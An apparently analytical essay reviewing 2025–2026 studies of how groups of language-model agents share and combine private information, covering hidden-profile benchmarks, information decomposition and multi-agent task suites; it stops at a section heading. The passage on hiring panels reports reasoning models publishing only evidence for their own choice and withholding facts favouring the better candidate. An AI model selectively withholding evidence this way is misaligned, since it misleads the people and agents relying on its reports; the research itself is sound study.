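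A team can beat its members' average without communicating. Three agents that are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, will be right 65% of the time if they take a majority vote without discussion. Falling short of the best member is more informative, because it means the team would have done better to let that member answer alone. But the team may not know who its best member is, so Pappu and colleagues also tell some teams who the expert is. If the team in the example then scored 0.75, its failure to identify the expert would account for 0.03 of the shortfall, and its failure to use a known expert for the other 0.15. They found that teams fell short mostly because they failed to use a known expert.

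Comparing a team with its best member can exaggerate a failure, because the best score is partly luck. If four agents, each right 60% of the time, answer 100 questions with independent errors, the highest of their scores will be about 65% on average. A team that scored 60% would then seem to fall 8% short of its best member, even though all four are equally good. Pappu and colleagues used 100 questions per benchmark, so luck could explain their smallest gaps, but not a gap of 41%.

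Pappu and colleagues also use a more demanding standard, the proportion of questions that at least one member answers correctly. A team would reach it if it always recognised the right answer among its members' answers. On multiple-choice questions, however, lucky guesses raise this proportion. If four agents guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 68% of the time, and no discussion could reveal which guess was right.

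Comparing a group with its members can be badly misleading when private information matters. In the constructed case with a baseline of 0.80, suppose each of the four agents scores 0.20 alone. The group's score of 0.35 is then well above its best member's, so the group has strong synergy. But the best member was easy to beat because no member could do well alone, and the group still lost more than half of what its combined information would have allowed.

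### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Scores measure how well a group did, but not whether its members depended on one another. Some researchers try to measure that dependence directly with information theory. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, give the example of two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter is useful alone, but together they reveal the message, so the information they carry is called synergistic. The information would be redundant if both letters contained the same message in plain text, and unique to one letter if only that letter contained a readable message.

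Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, gave this idea a mathematical form. It starts from mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, let R be the redundant information, U₁ and U₂ the unique information in each source, and S the synergistic information. Then:

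- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

For the two agents with fair bits who want to know whether the bits match, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and S is one bit. If both agents see the same bit and want to know what it is, the left-hand sides are all 1, so the whole bit is redundant.

The three equations usually can't determine all four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives only S − R. Older measures gave only this difference, so a result of zero could mean that synergy and redundancy were both absent or that they were present in equal amounts. Separating them requires a definition of R. Williams and Beer define it by taking the information that the less informative source gives about each possible outcome of Y, then averaging over the outcomes. A simpler rule sets R to the smaller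 of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y).

Both rules give a strange result when the target is simply the pair of bits. They set R to 1, even though the bits are independent and it seems obvious that each source contributes its own bit and nothing is redundant. Each source alone supplies one bit, so U₁ and U₂ are 0, and S must be 1 because the two sources together supply two bits. Researchers have proposed at least 19 ways to define the parts. Liardi and colleagues report no consensus on the best, partly because some of the properties people want from a definition contradict one another. An experimenter can avoid the dispute by building tasks in which neither source is informative alone, because R, U₁ and U₂ are then zero under any rule that keeps them from being negative.

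The result also depends on the choice of sources and target. If the sources are the members' private facts and the target is the right answer, synergy is a property of the task and shows how much the members need each other. Synergy is a property of the group's behaviour when the sources are the members' actions and the target is what the group does next.

### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) measured synergy in behaviour with a guessing game. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the group succeeds when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot send messages or see each other's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group.

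The game is hard because agents that each make a sensible correction can overshoot the target as a group. Suppose the target is 437 and ten agents all guess 50, for a total of 500, which is too high. If each agent lowers its guess by 10, the total is 400, which is too low. If each then raises its guess by 10, the total is 500 again. To reach 437, the agents must behave differently from one another. For example, most could keep their guesses while one or two adjust.

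Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, they also received a persona with a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, they received a persona and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

For each pair of agents, Riedl estimated how much synergistic information their current guesses held about their next guesses, and took the median over all pairs. A separate test looked at the whole group. If V is the group's error (the total minus the target) and X*ₖ* is agent *k*'s guess, the test computes

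I(V now; V next) − Σ*ₖ* I(X*ₖ* now; V next).

A positive result means that the group's error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do, even when their separate predictive contributions are added together. A negative result does not rule out synergy, because the sum counts redundant information more than once. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error, and whether they predicted it better than the best pair among them.

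Short records make all such estimates too high. If two agents choose "high" or "low" by flipping coins, their current choices hold no information about their next ones. But estimating the probabilities from counts over 15 steps would give about half a bit of information on average, and part of that would count as synergy. Riedl's records are often short because a game ends when the group succeeds. To limit the bias, Riedl reduced each guess to two levels, adjusted the counts for combinations that rarely occurred, and compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved that agent's habits but broke any alignment with the others.

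The time shift also guards against the problem with the pair of bits. Two agents that ignore each other and mostly repeat their own last guess resemble that case, so Williams and Beer's rule would find synergy between them. It would find the same false synergy in the shifted data, so the comparison would cancel it out. Riedl also repeated the analysis with the simpler rule for R, calling that rule conservative because it tends to overstate redundancy. But the three equations imply that S = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + R, so overstating redundancy overstates synergy by the same amount.

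The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the number, but the agents behaved differently. Every condition showed some synergy, including the one with no personas. In the first two conditions, however, the guesses of three agents predicted almost nothing about the group's next error. When agents were told to think about the others, the guesses of three agents clearly predicted that error, but no better than those of the best pair. Agents with personas also differed more consistently from one another, with some always guessing higher than others, and this was strongest when they were also told to think about the other agents.

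The evidence for synergy comes from many groups taken together and reveals little about any one of them. On the test of the whole group's error, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl's positive result comes from combining the p-values of many groups, and from medians above zero in all three conditions. The method may be able to compare ways of prompting a team, but an engineer could not use it to determine whether a particular team was coordinating.

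Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both (*p* = 0.014 for the interaction). Synergy alone might not help because the feedback depends on everybody's guesses at once, so agents that all follow the same simple rule can become statistically linked while the total swings back and forth past the target. Riedl suggests that redundancy reflects a common direction and synergy reflects complementary roles, and that a group needs both. This interpretation is plausible, but Riedl acknowledges that the evidence comes from a single task and that synergy, redundancy and success develop together, which makes it hard to tell what causes what.

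Equal scores can hide differences in how groups play the same game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares groups of people with groups of language models and finds that the models coordinated in a fundamentally different way even when they did as well as the people. Training the models to repeat their previous guess more often reduced the difference.

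Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that people should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Researchers use "synergy" for anything from a team outscoring its members to interactions inside a neural network, which makes their claims hard to compare. Riedl and Rosas accept that researchers must still choose the parts, the target, the time scale and the definition of redundancy. They also accept that the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more sources, so researchers can study a group of ten only through small subsets or summary figures. They do not want to replace simpler measures.

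Their standard helps test whether a team is more than the sum of its members. It is less useful for finding communication failures, because agents can behave synergistically without passing on any facts, as did Riedl's agents, which had no way to send messages.

### Counting messages and tracing actions

The record of who did what is the most direct evidence about communication. The simplest measure is message density, the number of messages divided by N(N − 1), where N is the number of agents. This is the average number of messages each agent sends to each other agent, so four agents that send 24 messages in total have a density of 2.

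Density can mislead when groups differ in size. In Silo-Bench, the density for one model fell from 2.80 in pairs to 0.14 in groups of 100, and Liu and colleagues describe the larger groups as communicating more sparsely. But with 99 possible partners, a density of 0.14 means about 14 messages per agent. That is more than the 2.8 in a pair, although the messages reached a smaller share of the group. Density also ignores content, so a message containing only "I agree" counts as much as one with the deciding fact.

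*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that is meant to measure whether actions were useful. It has 100 tasks in an online role-playing game, each for 3 to 20 agents with different skills and equipment. The agents cannot see each other's observations or plans and can coordinate only by chat. Each agent takes one action per round, and sending a message counts as an action.

Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE) is the share of a team's actions that contributed to achieving the goal. To identify these actions, a language model judge first marks those that directly achieved the goal. It then goes back through the rounds and marks every action that helped make an already marked action possible. In one task, a lumberjack must supply logs, a woodworker must turn logs into sticks, and a wizard must make a magic staff from five sticks and a bead. One team succeeded after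 27 actions, 12 of which contributed, so its CCE was 12/27, or 44%. A team that fails has a CCE of zero by definition.

| Model | Tasks solved | CCE, all tasks | CCE, solved tasks only | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 0.125 | about 0.63 | 7.5 |

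Shu and colleagues conclude from the best score of 0.320 that less than a third of all actions contributed to success. That is true only because every action in a failed task counts as useless. In the tasks that Gemini solved, about 61% of actions contributed. Dividing the overall CCE for DeepSeek by its success rate gives a figure for solved tasks about as high as the others, even though DeepSeek solved far fewer tasks. The overall CCE therefore mostly reflects the success rate. It also doesn't show where a failed team went wrong, since a team one step from finishing gets the same zero as one that did nothing.

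The judge seems fairly reliable. A human annotator agreed with 69 of 84 decisions, and two other judge models ranked the four models in the same order. Shu and colleagues told the judge to count any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the scores are upper bounds on the share of useful actions.

Models that sent more messages did not consistently do better. GPT-5 Mini sent the most and came third, while DeepSeek sent the fewest and came last. An agent that sends a message in this game cannot do anything else in that round, and GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions on chat in the tasks it failed. DeepSeek may have done poorly because it started sending messages late, in round 5 on average, compared with round 1 or 2 for the other models. With only four models, though, it is hard to separate the effect of their messages from their general ability.

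Shu and colleagues also changed what Gemini's agents could do. Without any communication, the teams solved 22.9% of tasks. A single agent with all the roles and items solved 28.6%, much less than the ordinary team, so using it as the baseline here would make the coordination gap negative. When one agent could see all messages and coordinate the others, the team solved 60%, which Shu and colleagues compare with the ordinary team's 52% on all 100 tasks. But figures such as 22.9% cannot come from one run of 100 tasks, which would give whole percentages. They fit a set of 35 tasks that the same paper uses elsewhere, on which the ordinary team solved 54.3%. If the figures come from that set, the team with a coordinator solved 21 tasks and the ordinary team 19, which is too small a difference to show that better communication helped. The gain from being able to communicate at all is larger and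 much more convincing.

Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams by type. The largest group was 23 stale or redundant messages, such as a question about sticks sent after the wizard had already made the staff. Others went to the wrong agent or announced too early that the task was finished. An experimenter can find these errors by reading the transcript, but must also know what information each agent started with to notice that an agent never sent a useful fact.

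## Why do agents leave the deciding facts unsaid?

Psychologists who study human groups know which facts each member starts with because they hand out the facts themselves. Their standard design is the hidden profile, a task in which the facts every member has favour a wrong option, but the members' private facts, when combined, reveal the right one.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and B has three strengths and six weaknesses, so A is better. All three judges know A's weaknesses and B's strengths. But each judge knows only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses, and no two judges know the same ones. Each judge therefore sees two strengths and three weaknesses in A, sees three strengths and two weaknesses in B, and prefers B. If they only compare opinions,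 they will immediately agree on B, the worse candidate.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in 1985 with a simulated political caucus. In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. They found that groups doing these tasks were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same analysis. Groups made better decisions when they pooled more of their private facts (*r* = 0.56) and, to a lesser extent, when they spent more of their discussion on those facts (*r* = 0.25). Mentioning a private fact at all may therefore matter more than dwelling on it, although correlations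 can't show what caused the better decisions.

### Why shared facts come up more often

Shared facts are more likely to come up by chance alone. Suppose each judge independently mentions each fact they know with probability 0.2. A private fact, which only one judge can mention, comes up 20% of the time, while a shared fact, which all three can mention, comes up 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time. After the discussion, a judge knows on average 2.8 of A's strengths (two from the start plus 20% of the other four) and all three of A's weaknesses. A judge who remembers everything and counts correctly would still tend to choose B, even though nobody hid anything or preferred to talk about shared facts.

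The imbalance gets worse as the group grows. With eight members, a shared fact comes up 83% of the time and a private fact still only 20%. This fits what psychologists have seen in human groups, which usually talk for longer and spend a larger share of the discussion on shared information as they grow from three members to eight.

Shared facts also have an advantage over private ones once somebody has mentioned them, because other members can confirm them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes give a related explanation based on memory in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*. If a member misremembers a shared fact, another can correct the mistake, but nobody can correct a mistake about a private fact. They conclude that groups do badly mainly because of how the problem is structured, and less because of how they share and process information. Forgetting is unlikely to explain why language-model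 agents do badly in short discussions, since their private facts stay in their prompts throughout.

Stating preferences first can also lead to premature consensus, which is agreement reached before the members have stated or checked the available evidence. If all three judges begin by saying that they prefer B, they have little reason to go through it. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40% of groups solved a hidden profile when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7% when they exchanged preferences first.

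### Where should the village go?

Li and colleagues built HiddenBench to test how language models handle hidden profiles. In one task, four agents lead a village that must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four have the same seven facts. Three describe the routes: a bridge to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. West City has hotels with supplies, and East Town has shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school that lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice.

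Each agent also has one private fact. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream will release water in a minute. Together, these facts rule out West City. The third knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out East Town. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by the driveway.

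None of the four private facts rules out a destination by itself. The third agent has no obvious reason to think that a supply truck matters unless the fourth mentions the fire, and the fourth is in the same position. Their silence is easier to excuse than a judge's failure to mention one of A's strengths, because each strength counts in A's favour whatever the other judges know.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the benchmark's 65 tasks, adapted five from studies of people, and selected the other 57 from 200 that GPT-4.1 had generated. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) counts 250 shared and 253 private facts across the tasks, or about four shared facts per task and one private fact per agent. The agents vote, discuss in messages of one or two sentences, and vote again. Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with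 80.7% for single agents with all the facts.

Results varied greatly by model. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro agents reached 67.1%, but discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap, scoring 75 points lower in groups than when a single agent had all the facts. Neither a model's size nor its score with all the facts reliably predicted how well its groups would do.

Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they had written to 24 groups of four people, who chatted for 15 minutes and earned a dollar or two for correct answers.

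| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

People gained a larger share of the possible improvement from discussion than GPT-4.1 did, even though GPT-4.1 was better at the tasks when it had all the facts. The comparison is rough because there were so few groups, but it suggests that an agent can be better at solving a puzzle and still be worse at pooling facts.

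### Longer talks, different prompts and more members

Li and colleagues tested what would help GPT-4.1 on the same three tasks. Longer discussions did not help much. Groups scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop after fifteen rounds is small compared with the margins of error. No discussion length brought the groups close to 73.3%.

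Prompts to cooperate left the score between 20% and 24%. Telling the agents that their information might differ raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share all their information raised it to 46.7%. In the standard version, nobody told the agents that their facts differed. An agent that assumes everyone has read the same list acts reasonably when it doesn't repeat the list, so whoever wrote the instructions is partly responsible for this failure.

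But the warning closed only about a quarter of the gap between 23.3% and 73.3%, and the instruction to share everything closed slightly less than half. Some of the remaining loss may be the members' own error, since an agent that withholds a fact after being told to share everything is breaking its rules. That instruction was hard to follow, though, because under the standard prompt agents also had to keep each message to one or two sentences, and each agent in the evacuation task has eight facts.

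Adding a contrarian had opposite effects on different models. Telling one of four GPT-4.1 agents to disagree raised the score from 23.3% to 49.2%, but telling a second agent to do the same lowered it. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents scored 88.9% without a contrarian and 30.6% with one. An instruction to disagree gives an agent no new facts, but it can keep a discussion going long enough for agents to share the facts they have. It can also disrupt a group that was already sharing them.

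GPT-4.1 generally did worse in larger groups, scoring 51.4% in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. Some of this decline is expected, because the instructions for generating the tasks required that the right answer be impossible to identify if any one private fact were missing. Every agent therefore has to share its fact. If each does so with probability 0.8, all the facts come out 51% of the time in a group of three, 41% in a group of four and 21% in a group of seven. Groups of seven scored much lower than 21%, so something else may also go wrong as groups grow. But Li and colleagues tested groups of five, six and seven on only five tasks each, and groups of six did better than groups of five, so the results are too uneven to show how quickly performance falls.

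### Can agents use the facts once they have them?

Li and colleagues ran 18 tasks, the three they had written and 15 drawn at random, to find out whether agents had failed to state the private facts or failed to use them. In one condition, the experimenters' software added everything an agent knew to its first message. In another, an additional agent summarised the discussion after each round, without adding new facts. The third condition was a two-stage protocol called Exchange-then-Decide.

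| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange-then-Decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Forced disclosure nearly eliminated the failure for both models, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. GPT-4.1's groups had failed mainly because their agents never stated the facts. The cause is less clear for Gemini, because the secretary had a large effect on its groups. Gemini's agents may have been stating facts that the others overlooked, or a written summary may have shown them which facts were still missing. Failing to combine facts that have already been exchanged is a separate problem.

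The scores for ordinary discussion in this test, 3.7% for GPT-4.1 and 17.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, look strangely low. Over all 65 tasks, the same models' groups averaged about 34% and 55%, and an unlucky draw of tasks is very unlikely to explain the gap. The test may have used shorter discussions or stricter scoring. Measured from the higher figures, forced disclosure would still have added 58 points for GPT-4.1 and 43 for Gemini, so the conclusion holds even if the size of the effect is doubtful.

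People respond differently to full disclosure than language models do. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people the record of a discussion in which members had shared all their information. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, because people tend to judge new evidence by whether it fits the preference they already have. Similar failures in people and language models may therefore have different causes. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) makes the same point, and draws only the practical lesson that a fact known to one member is not necessarily available to the group.

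Forced disclosure is a good test but often a poor remedy, because agents outside the benchmark may know far too much to send. Exchange-then-Decide requires agents to share much less. In each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. The protocol doesn't tell the agents that their information differs.

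Luck in choosing facts can't explain its success. An agent can share at most four facts in two rounds and has about five in a typical task. If it chose at random, it would include its private fact at most 80% of the time, and all four agents would do so at most 41% of the time. The groups did much better than that. GPT-4.1 agents seem able to pick out the facts that matter when somebody asks for facts, but they rarely do so in ordinary discussion.

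Asking for a reason against the leading option also suits these tasks unusually well, because in a hidden profile the leading option is wrong and the private facts count against it. Outside the benchmark, a private fact may just as easily mislead. Imel and colleagues built tasks in which they could vary who held the helpful facts and who held the misleading ones. They then gave a decision-maker notes that favoured whichever facts the fewest agents had stated. The decision-maker was right at least 90% of the time when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared. When the helpful facts were shared and the misleading ones private, accuracy fell to between 18% and 40%. A protocol that brings out private facts can therefore do harm if it also gives them extra weight.

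GPT-4.1's role in selecting the tasks also limits what the benchmark shows. Li and colleagues kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% with only their own. The filter therefore guarantees a wide gap between those two conditions for GPT-4.1. It did not use scores after discussion, so it didn't guarantee that discussion would fail, and models from other companies failed too. But only 57 of 200 candidates passed, even though GPT-4.1 wrote the candidates to be hidden profiles. The benchmark measures how groups do when they face a hidden profile, but not how often they would face one in ordinary work.

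### Do newer models speak up?

HiddenBench tested models from 2025 or earlier. Imel and colleagues reran its tasks in 2026 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning mode turned off. The model was right 89.7% of the time when it had all the facts, but the majority vote of its groups was right only 24.6% of the time. After two rounds of discussion, only 1.7% of the private facts had appeared in full in any message. The text search behind that figure would have missed facts that agents reworded, so the true share is probably higher.

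A separate copy of the model that read the whole discussion transcript chose correctly 25.6% of the time, less often than a copy that saw only the question and the options (35.9%, about what guessing would achieve). The agents had mostly passed on the misleading shared facts. Asking agents to state their evidence before recommending anything raised the transcript reader's accuracy by 31 points for one small, older model, Llama-3.1-8B, but made no detectable difference for another, Qwen2.5-7B.

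Agents can leave deciding facts unsaid even when they are told that they have private information. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) put nine models on hiring panels of five. In each of three rounds, every panellist published a recommendation and could also publish one of its private notes. Models that reason before answering tended to publish notes that supported their own choice and withhold those that pointed to the better candidate.

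Agents that share only the evidence for their own choice can lead the group to the weaker candidate. In this task, the shared briefing contains three findings in favour of the weaker candidate and one in favour of the stronger. An ordinary panellist has two more findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so the evidence it sees favours the weaker candidate by 4 to 3. If all five are ordinary panellists, their combined evidence favours the stronger candidate by 11 to 8. But if each publishes only the note that supports its own choice, the briefing and the published notes together favour the weaker candidate by 8 to 1. Every note is true, and each panellist has recommended the candidate that its own evidence supports, but the group needed them to report the evidence against their choice as well.

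GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, disclosed enough evidence for the right answer more often than the reasoning models did, though it made worse use of the evidence it had. Mansuri and colleagues also tested whether agents were hiding their real opinions. They asked each agent for a private answer and, in one experiment with four models, published that answer in place of its public one. This helped only GPT-4o-mini. Groups of the other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, lacked evidence, and more candour about their opinions could not have helped them because their public and private answers already matched.

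Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports the best result so far. Groups of four Claude agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, with 400 episodes per model. Most of the group voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5, and in between 17% and 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

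If four agents voted by flipping coins, at least three would pick the better option 31% of the time, so most of these models gained little or nothing from holding the deciding facts. Mythos 5 did far better, and Anthropic finds that more intelligent models do better on these tasks. Li and colleagues found no reliable pattern like this, but they compared models from four families on harder tasks with three or four options. Even Mythos 5 scored about 15 points lower when the facts were spread over four agents.

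### Trusting a lone voice

Stating a private fact helps only if the other agents believe it. In a hidden profile, a member with a deciding fact may have to persuade three others who already agree. Anthropic also tested the opposite skill, resisting a source that lies. A listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts about conditions it couldn't observe. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

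Anthropic points out that the two tests call for opposite behavior. An agent that gives more weight to a lone dissenter will solve more hidden profiles but will also be easier to fool. One that is more suspicious of reports that don't fit the consensus will catch more lies but also dismiss more true private facts.

Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two skills are compatible, and the structure of the tasks suggests how. In the scout experiment, other scouts had seen the same route and reported something different. In the evacuation task, three agents say nothing about the dam because they know nothing about it, so their silence is no evidence that it is safe. An agent can do well on both tasks if it counts disagreement only from agents who were in a position to observe the fact in dispute.

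This doesn't help when only one agent could have seen the fact. No other member could tell an honest report of the dam from an invented one. People handle such cases with reputations, courts that discount testimony from interested parties, and other institutions that deter lying. Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet and usually meet with no reputation to lose.

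## Why can a group exchange its facts and still answer wrongly?

Even if members state their private facts and believe one another, a group can still fail in two ways. The members may not combine the facts into the right answer, or they may understand the same message differently.

### How much do agents have to tell each other?

In 1979 the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded the study of communication complexity, the number of bits agents must exchange to compute an answer from data they hold separately. This measure excludes each agent's own calculations. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no instruction for each of 64 error codes, and another knows which code a machine is showing. If only the agent with the manual may speak, it must send essentially the whole manual, which takes about 64 bits. If the other agent speaks first, it can name the code in 6 bits and receive the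 answer in one more.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave this task to copies of the model Qwen3.5-27B. The manuals had 16 or 64 codes, and messages were limited to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). When the agent with the code spoke first, the group got all 100 cases right. When software instead sent the manual's entries in order until it reached the limit, the group got 74 right. The difference disappeared when the software used a compact encoding that fitted the whole manual within the limit. Having the agent with the code speak first therefore helps only if the other agent can't send the whole manual.

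Some tasks require more communication than others. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) prove that if all the agents know what to look for, finding one item takes a fixed amount of communication, however many agents the data is divided among. Following a chain of facts takes more communication with every link. To find the friend of Bob's boss, one agent must name the boss before another can tell which friendship matters.

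These results say how much agents must send, but an agent that receives enough may still calculate the wrong answer.

### Thirty tasks for up to 100 agents

Liu and colleagues sorted the 30 tasks of Silo-Bench into three levels of ten by communication complexity. At the first level, one agent can collect a single result from each of the others, as in finding the largest number. At the second, agents mostly need data from their neighbours in a sequence, as in computing a running total. At the third, any agent may need data from any other, as in sorting a long list. The agents worked in groups of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 and communicated by direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. Testing every combination with three open-weight models from 2025 took 1,620 runs.

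In the largest-number task, a program draws random whole numbers, divides them equally among the agents and records the largest. Suppose four agents receive (12, 47), (81, 5), (33, 60) and (74, 19). Their instructions state how many agents there are and that none can solve the task alone, but do not appoint a leader. All agents act at once in each round, and their messages arrive at the start of the next. In an efficient group, three agents would send 81, 60 and 74 to the first agent, which would compare them with its own 47 and send 81 back to all three. All four would then submit 81, after six messages.

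Real groups found a similar solution. In a group of 20 DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, nearly all messages went to Agent 0, although nobody had chosen it as the collector. Across all group sizes and ways of communicating, DeepSeek's agents submitted the right number 93% of the time.

Most tasks went much worse. On average, 36.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents got exactly the right answer, compared with 16.9% of GPT-OSS-120B agents and 8.2% of Qwen3-Next-80B agents. DeepSeek's score fell from 62% at the first level to 12% at the third, and from 61% in pairs to 18% in groups of 100.

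Liu and colleagues also compared groups of GPT-OSS-120B agents with the full-information baseline. Each cell shows the single agent's success rate, the group's success rate, and the relative coordination cost in brackets.

| Level | 2 agents' data | 10 agents' data | 50 agents' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.7% / 82.0% (15%) | 76.7% / 51.3% (33%) | 33.3% / 18.0% (46%) |
| Second | 90.0% / 62.0% (31%) | 73.3% / 22.0% (70%) | 30.0% / 6.0% (80%) |
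| Third | 80.0% / 41.0% (49%) | 60.0% / 9.0% (85%) | 26.7% / 0.0% (100%) |

### Did the facts arrive?

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but cannot integrate what they receive. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits the risk of a wrong decision into two parts, which helps test this conclusion. One part is the risk that would remain if the agent made the best possible use of its information. For example, if random numbers are divided into 100 equal shares and an agent has seen 28 of them, it will identify the largest number correctly only about 28% of the time, however well it reasons. The other part is the extra risk from using the information badly, and only this part is a failure of integration.

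The most common failure in Silo-Bench is of that kind. Liu and colleagues classified 301 runs, of which 153 succeeded, and found three types of failure:

- Premature submission, in 112 runs (37.2%): an agent answered before it had heard from enough of the others.
- Consensus failure, in 90 runs (29.9%): the agents submitted different answers.
- Computation error, in 86 runs (28.6%): an agent received all the data but submitted a wrong answer.

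A run can have more than one type of failure. Consensus failure is a symptom, since it occurs whenever some agents are right and others are wrong, whatever the reason. Computation error is the only type that clearly shows a failure to integrate information. Of the 86 runs with a computation error, 45 also had a premature submission. In the other 41, out of 148 failed runs, an agent miscalculated and nobody submitted too early. Even in those runs, the error may have been one agent's slip, such as answering 619 instead of 620.

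Liu and colleagues treat judging whether one has enough information as part of reasoning, so submitting too early fits their broad idea of a reasoning failure. It is not, however, a failure to combine facts already received. In one group of 100, Agent 77 heard from only 28 agents before submitting a checksum, a number that depends on every piece of data, and answered 208 instead of 114. It knew the group's size and had time to wait, since the limit was 100 rounds and successful runs averaged about eight. This looks like the member's error if members are expected to respond reasonably to what they know.

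Under the protocol, such an error can affect other agents. An agent takes no further part once it submits, so the others can no longer ask for any data it has not sent. If it submits hastily, a careful peer may be unable to finish.

Liu and colleagues also infer from a partial score that the agents held nearly all the information. On first-level tasks, DeepSeek's partial score was 88%, compared with 62% for exactly right answers. But the partial score at this level counts agents whose answers are close to the right one. Suppose 100 agents each hold ten random numbers between zero and a million, and one agent has heard from only half the group. Its answer for the largest number will be exactly right half the time, but within 1% of the truth more than 99% of the time. The agent could therefore earn partial credit with half the data missing.

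At the third level, groups of 50 or more had partial scores of 8% to 16% and no fully correct answers. An agent that received a tenth of a list and sorted it perfectly would score about 10%, so these scores don't show that agents received much of the information. DeepSeek's partial scores are also inconsistent, averaging about 59% across the three levels but 47% across the three ways of communicating, although both averages cover the same runs.

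Some failures look like calculation errors. The checksum requires the same messages as the largest number, one value from each agent, but DeepSeek scored only 6% on the checksum. Missing data could also explain that score, because a missing value almost always spoils a checksum but usually leaves the largest number unchanged. With direct messages, however, DeepSeek scored 0% on the checksum at every group size, including pairs, where each agent has only one peer to hear from. Missing data is an unlikely explanation there. If DeepSeek would also get the checksum wrong alone, this is a member's own error and not evidence about groups.

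A single GPT-OSS-120B agent given 50 agents' worth of data at the third level was wrong 73% of the time, so most of the group's failures would probably have happened even if the agents hadn't needed to communicate. Given two agents' worth, the single agent was wrong 20% of the time, while a pair that split the same data was wrong 59% of the time. Most of the pair's failures therefore came from dividing the data, but we can't tell from these scores whether the agents failed to send it or to combine it.

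### Delivering everything

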